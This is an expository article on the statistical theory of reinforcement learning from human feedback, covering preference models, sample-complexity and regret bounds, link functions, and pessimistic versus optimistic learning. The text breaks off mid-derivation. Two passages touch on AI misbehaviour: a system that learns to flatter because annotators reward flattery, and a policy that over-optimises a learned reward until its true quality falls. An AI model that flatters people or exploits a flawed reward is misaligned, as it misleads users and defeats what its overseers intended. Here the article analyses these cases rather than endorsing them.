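# Theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning from human feedback with general function approximation: confidence sets and non-convex constrained optimisation

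## What is being guaranteed when a reward is learned from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers of the leading language models use it, and earlier researchers used it to train game-playing agents. Annotators first compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model, usually a neural network, learns to score outputs consistently with their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that its outputs score highly.

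Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the recipe OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT. OpenAI fitted the reward model to comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000. Engineers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with a small layer that returns a single number for a prompt and its response.

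The theoretical question is how many comparisons this procedure needs to produce a system close to the best possible. Most papers that prove theorems about this call the subject preference-based reinforcement learning. Their guarantees concern the final system's behaviour, measured by the reward that drives the annotators' choices. A guarantee can hold even if the reward model is badly wrong about outputs that no sensible system would produce. If annotators favour flattery, then flattery is part of that reward, and a system that flatters well counts as a success.

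### The formal setting

The theorems use the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. At each of $H$ steps, the learner is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$. These probabilities are called the transitions, $H$ is the horizon, and the sequence $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$ is a trajectory. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each situation.

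For a language model, the state can be the prompt plus the text so far, and the action can be the next token (a word or a piece of one), which makes $H$ the length of the response. Lambert describes the more common formulation, in which the entire response is one action and $H = 1$. In both formulations, the transitions within a single response are known, because each new token is added to the end of the text. A robot's transitions are generally not known in advance, and many of the theorems cover transitions that the learner must estimate along with the reward.

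Ordinary reinforcement learning attaches a reward to every step and adds them up. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the true reward $r^*$ assign one number, between 0 and $r_{\max}$, to the whole trajectory. This is more general and it suits text. A summary might deserve a high score for mentioning a fact once and a low score for mentioning it twice, so the sentence that mentions it has no score of its own. The price is that the best policy may have to take account of everything that has happened so far in the episode, not just the current state. The value of a policy is its expected reward:

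$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[r^*(\tau)\right].$$

The learner observes pairs of trajectories and, for each pair, one bit recording which trajectory the annotator chose. It never observes $r^*$. The probability that the annotator chooses one trajectory over the other is an increasing function, called the link function, of the difference between their rewards.

Some such assumption is necessary, because a policy with high expected reward can lose most of its comparisons. In an example from *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), one policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while a second always earns 0.01. If annotators always pick the trajectory with the higher reward, the first policy loses nine comparisons in ten, although its expected reward is ten times that of the second. The paper also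 proves that with noiseless comparisons three policies can form a cycle in which each beats the next, so the comparisons don't identify a best policy.

### Function classes and realizability

No finite dataset can determine an arbitrary $r^*$, so the learner searches a function class $\mathcal{G}_r$, a set of candidate reward functions chosen in advance. Realizability is the assumption that $r^*$ belongs to this set. If it fails, even the best candidate may be a poor reward function, and more data will not change that.

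The simplest class is tabular, where the learner keeps a separate number for every state and action. The resulting bounds grow with the number of states and actions, so they are acceptable for a small maze but too large to be useful for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, almost none of which will ever appear in any dataset.

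A linear class does better by assuming a known feature map $\phi$ that turns each trajectory into a list of $d$ numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, $r(\tau) = \langle \phi(\tau), \theta \rangle$, and only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. For language models, the features can come from the network's internal representation of the text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list the dimension of this representation for several models, from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. With a linear class, fitting the reward amounts to logistic regression on differences between feature vectors, which statisticians know how to solve.

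But a linear class needs $\phi$ to stay fixed. Liu and colleagues describe training that adjusts all of the reward model's parameters, so the features change along with the last-layer weights. A theorem about fixed features covers only the last layer of such a model. Realizability is also a strong assumption here, because some weighting of features learned for predicting text would have to reproduce the annotators' reward exactly.

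Theorems with general function approximation replace the linear structure with an arbitrary function class, which may consist of neural networks, and their bounds depend on a measure of the class's complexity. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses no reward function at all. Its class contains functions $f(\tau_1, \tau_2)$ that give the probability that $\tau_1$ beats $\tau_2$, and the only condition on them is that $f(\tau_1, \tau_2) + f(\tau_2, \tau_1) = 1$. Realizability then means that the true preference function is in the class. The paper also assumes that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

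### The price of a large class

A larger class makes realizability easier to believe, but it also contains more wrong candidates that might fit the data by luck. A short calculation gives the cost. Take a class of $M$ candidates and a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how badly a candidate predicts one comparison. For any single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that its average loss on $N$ independent comparisons is more than $\epsilon$ away from its true average: the bound is $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens to at least one of the $M$ candidates is at most $M$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, it is enough to have

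$$N \ge \frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a thousand candidates need about 530 comparisons and a million need about 875, because the number of comparisons depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm.

Most interesting classes are infinite, and for them a covering number replaces $M$. The $\epsilon$-covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within $\epsilon$ of one of them. Proofs about maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate that makes the observed choices most probable, often use the bracketing number instead. A bracket is a pair of functions, a lower and an upper, that are never more than $\epsilon$ apart, and the bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets needed so that every member of the class lies between the two functions of some bracket. These proofs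 use brackets because likelihoods involve logarithms, which can differ greatly even when the probabilities are close, as with 0.001 and 0.000001. The upper function of a bracket limits how likely any member inside can make the data. Zhan and colleagues note that for comparisons the two numbers are of the same order, because each comparison has only two outcomes.

For the linear class, they show that if the feature vectors have length at most $R$ and the weight vectors length at most $B$, then under the most common link function the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most of order $d \log(BR/\epsilon)$. This matches a grid argument, since covering a $d$-dimensional ball of weights finely enough takes roughly $(BR/\epsilon)^d$ points, and the logarithm of that is $d \log(BR/\epsilon)$.

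A neural network whose weights occupy $b$ bits can represent at most $2^b$ functions, so the logarithm of its covering number is at most $0.69b$. For a reward model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, this limit is about 78 billion, compared with InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, so a bound that uses it is valid but too loose to be useful. The covering number may be far smaller, because many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, but a theorem for general classes does not estimate it for any particular network. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) likewise states its general result in terms of covering numbers, then specialises it to linear models, where the logarithm is again about the feature dimension.

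### The two forms of guarantee

When the comparisons already exist and the learner can collect no more, the setting is offline. The learner receives $N$ labelled pairs of trajectories and returns a policy $\hat\pi$. The guarantee has the form

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta,$$

and the sample complexity is the number $N$ that suffices for it. Here $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ is a target policy to compete with. It can be the optimal policy $\pi^*$, provided that the dataset holds enough information about the trajectories that $\pi^*$ would produce.

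Sample complexity also applies to a learner that gathers its own data and is judged only on the policy it finally returns. Xu and colleagues count comparisons separately from steps in the environment, since human judgements usually cost more. If a simulator can start from any state and preferences satisfy a consistency condition, their method needs on the order of $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ comparisons and $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Both bounds include the factor $SA$ because the method is tabular.

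Regret is the stricter measure for a learner that interacts, because it counts the cost of learning as well as the result. In each of $T$ episodes the learner runs two policies, $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$, and sees which of the two trajectories the annotator prefers. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, define the regret as

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J(\pi^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left( J(\pi_t^1) + J(\pi_t^2) \right) \right].$$

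A learner that never improves has regret proportional to $T$. If regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many episodes halve it. A regret bound therefore also gives a sample complexity bound. A policy drawn at random from those already played has an expected shortfall of $\text{Reg}(T)/T$, which falls below $\epsilon$ after on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

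Chen and colleagues have no reward in their model, so they measure regret by how far the best policy's probability of beating each policy played exceeds one half. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that regret in rewards and regret in preferences agree up to constant factors when features and weights have length at most 1. Their proof depends on defining the probability that one policy beats another as the link function applied to the difference in expected reward. Chen and colleagues instead average over comparisons of individual trajectories. Under that definition this agreement can fail, and the gambling policy above is an extreme case.

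### Few comparisons and feasible computation

Both forms of guarantee concern the amount of data needed, not computing time. An algorithm is statistically efficient if it needs few comparisons and computationally efficient if a computer can run it in reasonable time. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) treat the two as separate issues in the tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. In RLHF with general function classes, an algorithm can be statistically efficient but far from computationally efficient.

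The offline algorithm of Zhan and colleagues has sample complexity polynomial in the relevant quantities whenever the data cover the target policy. But to run it, the learner must find the policy with the highest worst-case value over all reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The theorem assumes an exact solution to this problem. Zhan and colleagues call this step "computationally hard in general" and suggest a practical version that turns the constraint into a penalty.

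### How the results developed

The theory grew out of duelling bandits, studied by Yue and colleagues in 2012, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins. This is the special case with a single state and $H = 1$. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019, published 2020), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for the case with many states. It was tabular and asymptotic, so it gave no bound for any particular number of episodes. Xu and colleagues supplied finite-time bounds in 2020, also for tables. In 2021 Pacchiano and colleagues let preferences depend linearly on $d$ features of the whole trajectory. They obtained regret of order $(\sqrt{d} + H^2 + S)\sqrt{dT} + \sqrt{SATH}$, up to logarithms, for a learner that must also estimate the transitions. This bound still depends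 on the numbers of states $S$ and actions $A$. Chen and colleagues removed that dependence in 2022 with the first result for general function classes, a regret of order $\text{poly}(dH)\sqrt{T}$. Their $d$ measures the complexity of the class, combining logarithms of covering numbers with the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a learner can still predict badly after fitting all its past data. Zhan and colleagues gave the offline counterpart in 2023. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reached regret of order $\log T$ with a general class, but for one-step problems of prompt and response, and with an objective that also penalises departure from a reference policy.

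## How are pairwise and k-wise comparisons modelled?

With a link function $\sigma$, an annotator prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\left(r^*(\tau_1) - r^*(\tau_2)\right),$$

and most of the theory also assumes that $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ and $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$. These two conditions mean that the annotator is indifferent between equally good trajectories and that the order of presentation has no effect.

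The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model is the special case with the logistic link, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. Under BTL, the odds that $\tau_1$ wins are $e^{r^*(\tau_1) - r^*(\tau_2)}$, which sets the scale of rewards. Annotators choose the item with the higher reward 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. The model has no outcome for a tie, although some labelling schemes let the labeller declare no preference, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes for robot learning.

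### Only differences in reward can be learned

Adding 5 to every reward leaves every difference unchanged, so the probability of every dataset also stays the same. The constant therefore can't be identified from comparisons, however many are collected. The ambiguity is larger for language models because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. Adding a different constant for each prompt then doesn't change the reward model's fit, so its scores for responses to different prompts may not be comparable.

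The added constant doesn't affect which policy is best, since it raises the value of every policy equally and the policy doesn't choose its prompts, but the proofs still have to account for it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the weights of its linear reward to sum to zero. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) compares every trajectory with one fixed trajectory $\tau_0$ and learns $r^*(\tau) - r^*(\tau_0)$.

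### Kappa: the cost of near-certain preferences

Comparisons give information about probabilities, and the learner has to convert these into rewards. The conversion is poor where the link is flat. Let $R$ be the largest possible difference between two rewards, and define

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\min_{|x| \le R} \sigma'(x)}.$$

An error of $\Delta$ in a probability can then become an error of up to $\kappa\Delta$ in a reward difference. For the logistic link, $\sigma'(x) = 1/(2 + e^x + e^{-x})$, so $\kappa = 2 + e^R + e^{-R}$. At large $R$, $\kappa$ is close to one over the probability that the worse item wins when the two rewards differ by $R$.

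Since $N$ comparisons of a pair determine its probability to within roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, they determine the reward difference to within roughly $\kappa/\sqrt{N}$. An error of at most $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for the maximum likelihood estimate of a linear reward with $d$ features. Apart from a regularisation term, its root-mean-square error in reward difference, over the pairs in the dataset, is at most a constant times

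$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The last column below gives the $N$ that this bound requires for an error of 0.1, with 100 features, $\delta = 0.05$ and the unspecified constant set to 1.

| Reward range $R$ | Chance that the better item wins at the extreme | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ | Comparisons required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 | 270,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 | 230 million |
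| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million | 5 trillion |

At $R = 10$ the bound is true but useless, because nobody will collect trillions of human judgements. (Zhu and colleagues put $LB$ in the exponent of their result for pairs, where $L$ bounds the length of the features and $B$ that of the weights. Rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by $2LB$, which is the exponent they use later for rankings split into pairs.)

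The square in $\kappa^2/N$ is partly an artefact of the argument. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are easier to estimate than probabilities near one half, and classical large-sample theory gives a squared error proportional to $\kappa/N$. That would still be exponential in $R$, and large values of $R$ are not unusual. Wang and colleagues let the reward of a trajectory range from 0 to $H$, so under BTL their $\kappa$ grows like $e^H$. For language models, a question with one correct answer can produce a preference close to certainty.

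### Choosing comparisons between near equals

The exponential factor depends on which pairs the annotator sees. Suppose two good responses have rewards 9 and 10 and a weak one has reward 0. The good responses beat the weak one 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, and it takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons to tell these rates apart. If the annotator compares the two good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about twenty comparisons are enough to identify it.

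Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) base an algorithm, SE-POPO, on this observation in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. In each round the annotator compares a response from the policy under training with one from a second policy, the sampler. The sampler stays fixed for many rounds, and then the trained policy replaces it.

A weak sampler is still useful at the start. The best policy almost always beats it, so a policy that beats it nearly as often must exceed the sampler's reward by at least a constant. After about $R$ replacements, the sampler is good enough that the responses being compared are close in reward. The proof then uses the fact that if a response's reward exceeds that of the sampler's response by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in the probability of beating the sampler. This replaces $\kappa$ with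 a factor linear in $R$.

With $M$ candidate reward functions, the number of samples needed for an $\epsilon$-optimal policy is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{d R^7 \log(M/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

This answers an open question from 2024, when every known bound for online RLHF under BTL was exponential in the reward range. The bound is mainly useful for large $R$, though. Ignoring constants, $R^7$ is about 78,000 at $R = 5$, which is larger than $\kappa^2$. At $R = 10$ it is 10 million, about fifty times smaller than $\kappa^2$. The theorem also assumes the preference probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. Logistic probabilities don't generally have this form when the reward is linear in $d$ features, so the $d$ in the bound could be large. An extension in the paper replaces $d$ with a more general complexity measure.

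The same paper tests the underlying idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a trained preference model in place of annotators. After two iterations, the win rate over the original model was almost the same whether training used pairs drawn entirely from the current policy (86.95%) or pairs that included a response from the original model (86.83%). But the first method gave a higher average reward, −3.35 against −4.09. A policy that already wins most of its comparisons with the original model learns little more from them. SE-POPO as a whole gave only a small practical gain, with a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts against 72.4% for a baseline with no exploration bonus.

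### When the link function is unknown

These results assume that the learner knows the link function $\sigma$. Wang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge the best policy can be impossible to identify, even if there are only two candidates for $\sigma$.

The choice of link function can change which policy has the higher expected reward. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 64.6% of the time, B to C 59.9% of the time, and A to C 73.1% of the time. Under the logistic link, the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.4 and 0, up to a constant. But another increasing link takes the same three values at differences of 0.7, 0.3 and 1, which makes the rewards 1, 0.3 and 0. Suppose one policy always produces B, while a second produces A with probability 0.35 and C otherwise. The second policy has an expected reward of 0.35 under both links, so it is worse than the first under the logistic link and better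 under the other. More comparisons of A, B and C can't determine which policy is better.

Annotators who never make mistakes would cause the same problem, because we could learn from their choices that A is better than B and B better than C, but not by how much. Wang and colleagues prove this too, and it is one reason the theorems require the slope of the link to stay above zero. The problem disappears when a policy can choose its outcome directly, as when a language model selects one response to a known prompt, because the best response is then the one that beats each of the others at least half the time, whatever the link.

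Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the impossibility result by comparing policies instead of estimating a reward. Their method, which they first called ZSPO in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, perturbs the policy's parameters in a random direction, runs the old and the new policy $b$ times each, and asks the annotator which batch of $b$ trajectories is better on average. It repeats this $m$ times and takes a majority vote. The parameters move in the direction of the perturbation if the new policy wins, and in the opposite direction otherwise. When $b$ is large, a batch's mean reward is close to the policy's value, so the vote favours the policy with the higher value under any increasing link.

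For a policy with $p$ parameters, after $n$ updates, the expected length of the gradient of the policy's value is at most of order

$$\sqrt{p}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,m^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\epsilon_b}\right),$$

up to logarithms, where $\epsilon_b$ is the smallest difference in value that comparisons of batches can reliably detect. Zhang and Ying show that it is at most of order $H/\sqrt{b}$. The bound contains the slope of the link at zero, which is 1/4 for BTL, in place of $\kappa$, because the method always compares two nearby policies.

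This approach has considerable drawbacks. A small gradient means only that no small change to the parameters would improve the policy much, which can be true of a policy far from the best one. Halving either of the last two terms takes sixteen times as many votes or batches sixteen times as large, but the paper concedes that people may not be able to judge the average quality of a large batch.

In experiments on two simulated robots, Zhang and Ying used a single vote and a single trajectory per policy. On the HalfCheetah robot, a similar method that assumes a logistic link reached an average return of about 1,730 when the simulated annotator used that link and 1,350 when the annotator used a linear one. Sign-SZPO reached about 1,590 and 1,540 in the same two cases. Assuming the wrong link can therefore reduce returns. But the method that trained a separate reward model performed badly on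 both robots even with the correct link, so the link was not its main problem.

### Rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

Annotators often see more than two items at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends BTL to a ranking of $k$ items. It describes an annotator who picks a favourite with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, then picks a favourite from those left, and continues until the ranking is complete. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the rewards in ranked order, the probability of the ranking is

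$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r_j} + e^{r_{j+1}} + \cdots + e^{r_k}}.$$

For three items with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best item comes first with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e + 1) \approx 0.665$. The middle item then beats the worst with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.731$, so the correct ranking has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 \approx 0.49$. The exact reverse has probability 0.024, and a random guess would be right one time in six.

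Equivalently, each item's reward receives independent Gumbel noise, and the annotator ranks the items by their noisy rewards. The order of any single pair then follows BTL. The orders of two pairs are independent if the pairs have no item in common, because they depend on different noise terms, but not if they share an item.

### Three meanings of k-wise feedback

Theoretical papers use "k-wise comparison" for three kinds of data. Zhu and colleagues use it to mean a full Plackett-Luce ranking. They treat $k$ as a small constant, citing advice that people should rank no more than seven options at a time.

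In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen and colleagues treat a $k$-wise comparison as separate judgements of all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own noise. These judgements can contradict one another, which can't happen in a ranking. For example, with rewards 2, 1 and 0 under BTL, the three judgements form a cycle about 13% of the time. Their algorithm uses the additional judgements to reduce the part of the regret that comes from not knowing the preferences. They leave true rankings as an open problem.

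Wang and colleagues take a Plackett-Luce ranking of $k$ items and keep only disjoint pairs, which gives $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor$ independent comparisons. Their reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning needs many comparisons of the same trajectory with $\tau_0$, so they propose putting several copies of both into a single list. They doubt this would work in practice. An annotator who sees two copies of A and two of B will presumably treat identical copies alike, whereas the Plackett-Luce model gives each copy its own random noise.

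For $k = 4$ the three kinds of data compare as follows.

| Feedback on four items | Possible answers | Pairwise results | Equivalent number of independent comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ranking (Zhu and colleagues) | 24 | 6, dependent | 3.8 |
| All pairs judged separately (Chen and colleagues) | 64 | 6, independent | 6 |
| Disjoint pairs from a ranking (Wang and colleagues) | 4 | 2, independent | 2 |

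The last column uses Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data determine a parameter, for the case where all four items are equally good. When $k$ items are equally good, a ranking of them carries as much information as $2\left(k - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \cdots - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)$ independent pairwise comparisons. A ranking of seven items contains 21 pairs but carries only as much information as about 9 independent comparisons. The information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to $k$, while the number of pairs grows roughly as $k^2$.

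### Fitting the ranking or splitting it into pairs

Zhu and colleagues compare two ways to fit a reward to rankings. One maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole ranking. The other splits each ranking into its $k(k-1)/2$ pairs and maximises

$$\sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

as if the pairs were independent. OpenAI used splitting for InstructGPT.

If the annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and the reward is linear in known features, then for both estimates the error in reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the data, shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ rankings. This guarantee does not cover items unlike those in the dataset.

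The finite-sample bounds are better for splitting rankings into pairs than for using the full likelihood. Unlike the bound for splitting, the bound for the full likelihood requires a number of rankings proportional to $k^4$, a factor of 256 at $k = 4$. It also has a worse exponential dependence on the size of the rewards. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to loose analysis, and their large-sample result supports this explanation because the full likelihood has the smaller variance as $N$ grows. A maximum likelihood estimate under the correct model is asymptotically as precise as the data allow, while splitting treats dependent pairs as independent.

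The difference in efficiency can be modest. When all the items are equally good, the large-sample variances imply that splitting needs about 6% more rankings for the same precision at $k = 4$, and about 12% more at $k = 7$. But splitting requires only that the individual pairs follow BTL, whereas the full likelihood also requires the dependence between pairs to be modelled correctly. This may help to explain why a pairwise loss did better than a listwise loss in most cases in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trained reward models on ranked lists of trajectories.

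The $k^4$ factor illustrates a wider problem with the theory. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, observe that earlier guarantees for ranking feedback, including those of Zhu and colleagues, don't improve as the lists get longer, and sometimes worsen. A ranking of five items contains a ranking of any four of them, so a learner that can ignore an item can't be worse off with the longer list. The deterioration is therefore a defect of the bounds, which Lee and colleagues set out to fix.

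### Preferences without a reward

All the models above assign each item a single number, which rules out cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Tversky, published in 1969, in which people's preferences violated this rule. Cycles can also arise among annotators who are each consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. An annotator drawn at random prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A with probability 2/3 each. No single reward function reproduces these probabilities, even though each annotator has a reward function.

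A general preference function, such as those in Chen and colleagues' class, allows cyclic preferences because it gives the probability for each pair directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses an equivalent object, the preference margin. The margin is positive when the first outcome is preferred and zero under indifference, and it changes sign when the outcomes are swapped.

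The best policy is then one that no other policy beats more than half the time, and Chen and colleagues assume that such a policy exists. In the example above no single response qualifies, since each loses to one of the others two thirds of the time. But a policy that picks A, B or C with equal probability wins half the time against any of them. Wang and colleagues point out that the assumption holds in general if the learner may choose from randomised policies. They call the best policy the von Neumann winner. It is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and the annotator decides who wins.

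If a reward exists and the transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest reward. With random transitions the two can differ, as in the example where annotators make no mistakes and a policy relies on a rare large reward.

A general preference function doesn't automatically remove $\kappa$ either. Chen and colleagues' guarantee depends on the eluder dimension of the class of preference functions. When these functions apply an increasing link to a linear score, the paper's bound on that dimension is proportional to $d$ times the square of the ratio between the link's steepest and flattest slopes. For the logistic link, this ratio is $\kappa/4$, or about 5,500 at $R = 10$.

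## Why is the best-fitting reward model not enough?

The greedy policy, which scores highest under the fitted reward model, can stay bad however many comparisons the annotators make. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four responses whose rewards are linear in three features, with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
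| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The dataset has $N-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the second feature, their comparisons determine the second weight accurately. All the information about the first weight comes from the single remaining comparison. The worse response, $a_2$, wins it with probability 27%. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) then makes the first weight positive, and the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ instead of $a_4$, which costs at least 1. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $N$ is. (For large $N$ it is about 0.27.)

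A pessimistic learner scores each response by its lowest reward relative to $a_3$ under any weights that fit the data reasonably well. One comparison can't rule out a negative first weight, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ score badly. But $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ only in the second feature, so its score approaches its true advantage of 0.1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy loses at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt{N}$.

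The example relies on annotators comparing $a_2$ with $a_3$ only once, even as $N$ grows. If they compared the two in any fixed fraction of cases, the estimate would converge and the greedy policy would succeed. But with many possible responses, some will always have few comparisons. Suppose annotators compare each of 100 weak responses twice with a good response whose reward is higher by 1. Each weak response has a 7% chance of winning both comparisons, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the hundred will. A learner that maximises the fitted reward is likely to pick one of these lucky responses. Zhu and colleagues connect their result to a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which training a policy on a learned reward first raised and then lowered the policy's true reward.

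### Three responses and 102 comparisons

A smaller example shows what the alternatives to greed do. Response A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and C beats A in both of the only two comparisons between them. Let $x = r(A) - r(B)$ and $y = r(C) - r(A)$, and suppose the class allows each of these differences to be anything from −4 to 4. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(x, y) = 70 \log \sigma(x) + 30 \log \sigma(-x) + 2 \log \sigma(y).$$

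The terms in $x$ are largest when $\sigma(x) = 0.7$, which gives $x = \log(7/3) \approx 0.85$. The term in $y$ keeps increasing with $y$, so the estimate of $y$ is 4, the largest value the class allows. The best-fitting model therefore predicts that C beats A 98% of the time, and the greedy policy picks C based on two comparisons.

Now keep every pair $(x, y)$ whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the maximum. At $y = 4$ the last term is −0.036. With $x$ at its best value, $y$ therefore has to satisfy $2\log\sigma(y) \ge -2.036$. This means $\sigma(y) \ge 0.361$, or $y \ge -0.57$, so the reward of C minus that of A can be anything from −0.57 to 4. The same calculation for $x$ gives a range from 0.42 to 1.30. (If the class instead required every reward to lie between 0 and 4, the difference between C and B could not exceed 4 either, and the range for $y$ would be −0.61 to 3.58.)

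A pessimist who uses A as the baseline scores each response by its lowest possible advantage over A. The scores are 0 for A, −1.30 for B and −0.57 for C, so the pessimist keeps A. An optimist uses the highest possible advantage over A instead. Those scores are 0 for A, −0.42 for B and 4 for C, so the optimist tries C.

Pessimism suits a learner that can't collect more data, because nothing will correct a bad choice. An optimistic learner needs further comparisons to find out whether its choice was good. If C lost its next nine comparisons with A, the whole range for $y$ would fall below zero and the optimistic learner would return to A.

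### What pessimism guarantees

The same reasoning works for any reward class. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a confidence set, meaning a set of reward functions that contains the true reward $r^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under the reward function $r$, and

$$D_r(\pi) = J_r(\pi) - J_r(\mu_{\text{ref}})$$

for its advantage over a fixed reference $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ maximises $\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} D_r(\pi)$. If $r^*$ is in the set, its loss against any target policy satisfies

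$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) &= D_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - D_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \\
&\le D_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} D_r(\hat\pi) \\
&\le D_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} D_r(\pi_{\text{tar}}) \\
&\le w(\pi_{\text{tar}}),
\end{aligned}
$$

where the width $w(\pi)$ is the largest value of $D_r(\pi)$ over the set minus the smallest. The second line holds because the worst case over a set containing $r^*$ can't exceed the value at $r^*$. The third line holds because $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case of all policies, including the target.

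The bound depends only on the uncertainty about the target. The corresponding bound for the greedy policy has an extra term, the amount by which the fitted reward overestimates the value of the policy the learner chose. This term causes the failure above, because a learner that maximises an estimate tends to choose policies whose value the estimate overstates.

Pessimism is guaranteed to compete only with policies that the data cover well. In the three-response example, with A as both reference and target, the width is zero, so the pessimistic method does at least as well as A. With C as the target, the width is 4.57, so the bound guarantees very little. If C is better than A by 4, the pessimistic method does 4 worse than C by keeping A.

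### What optimism guarantees

In episode $t$, an optimistic learner has a confidence set $\mathcal{R}_t$ based on earlier comparisons and plays the policy $\pi_t$ that maximises $\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_t} D_r(\pi)$. If $r^*$ is in the set, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) &= D_{r^*}(\pi^*) - D_{r^*}(\pi_t) \\
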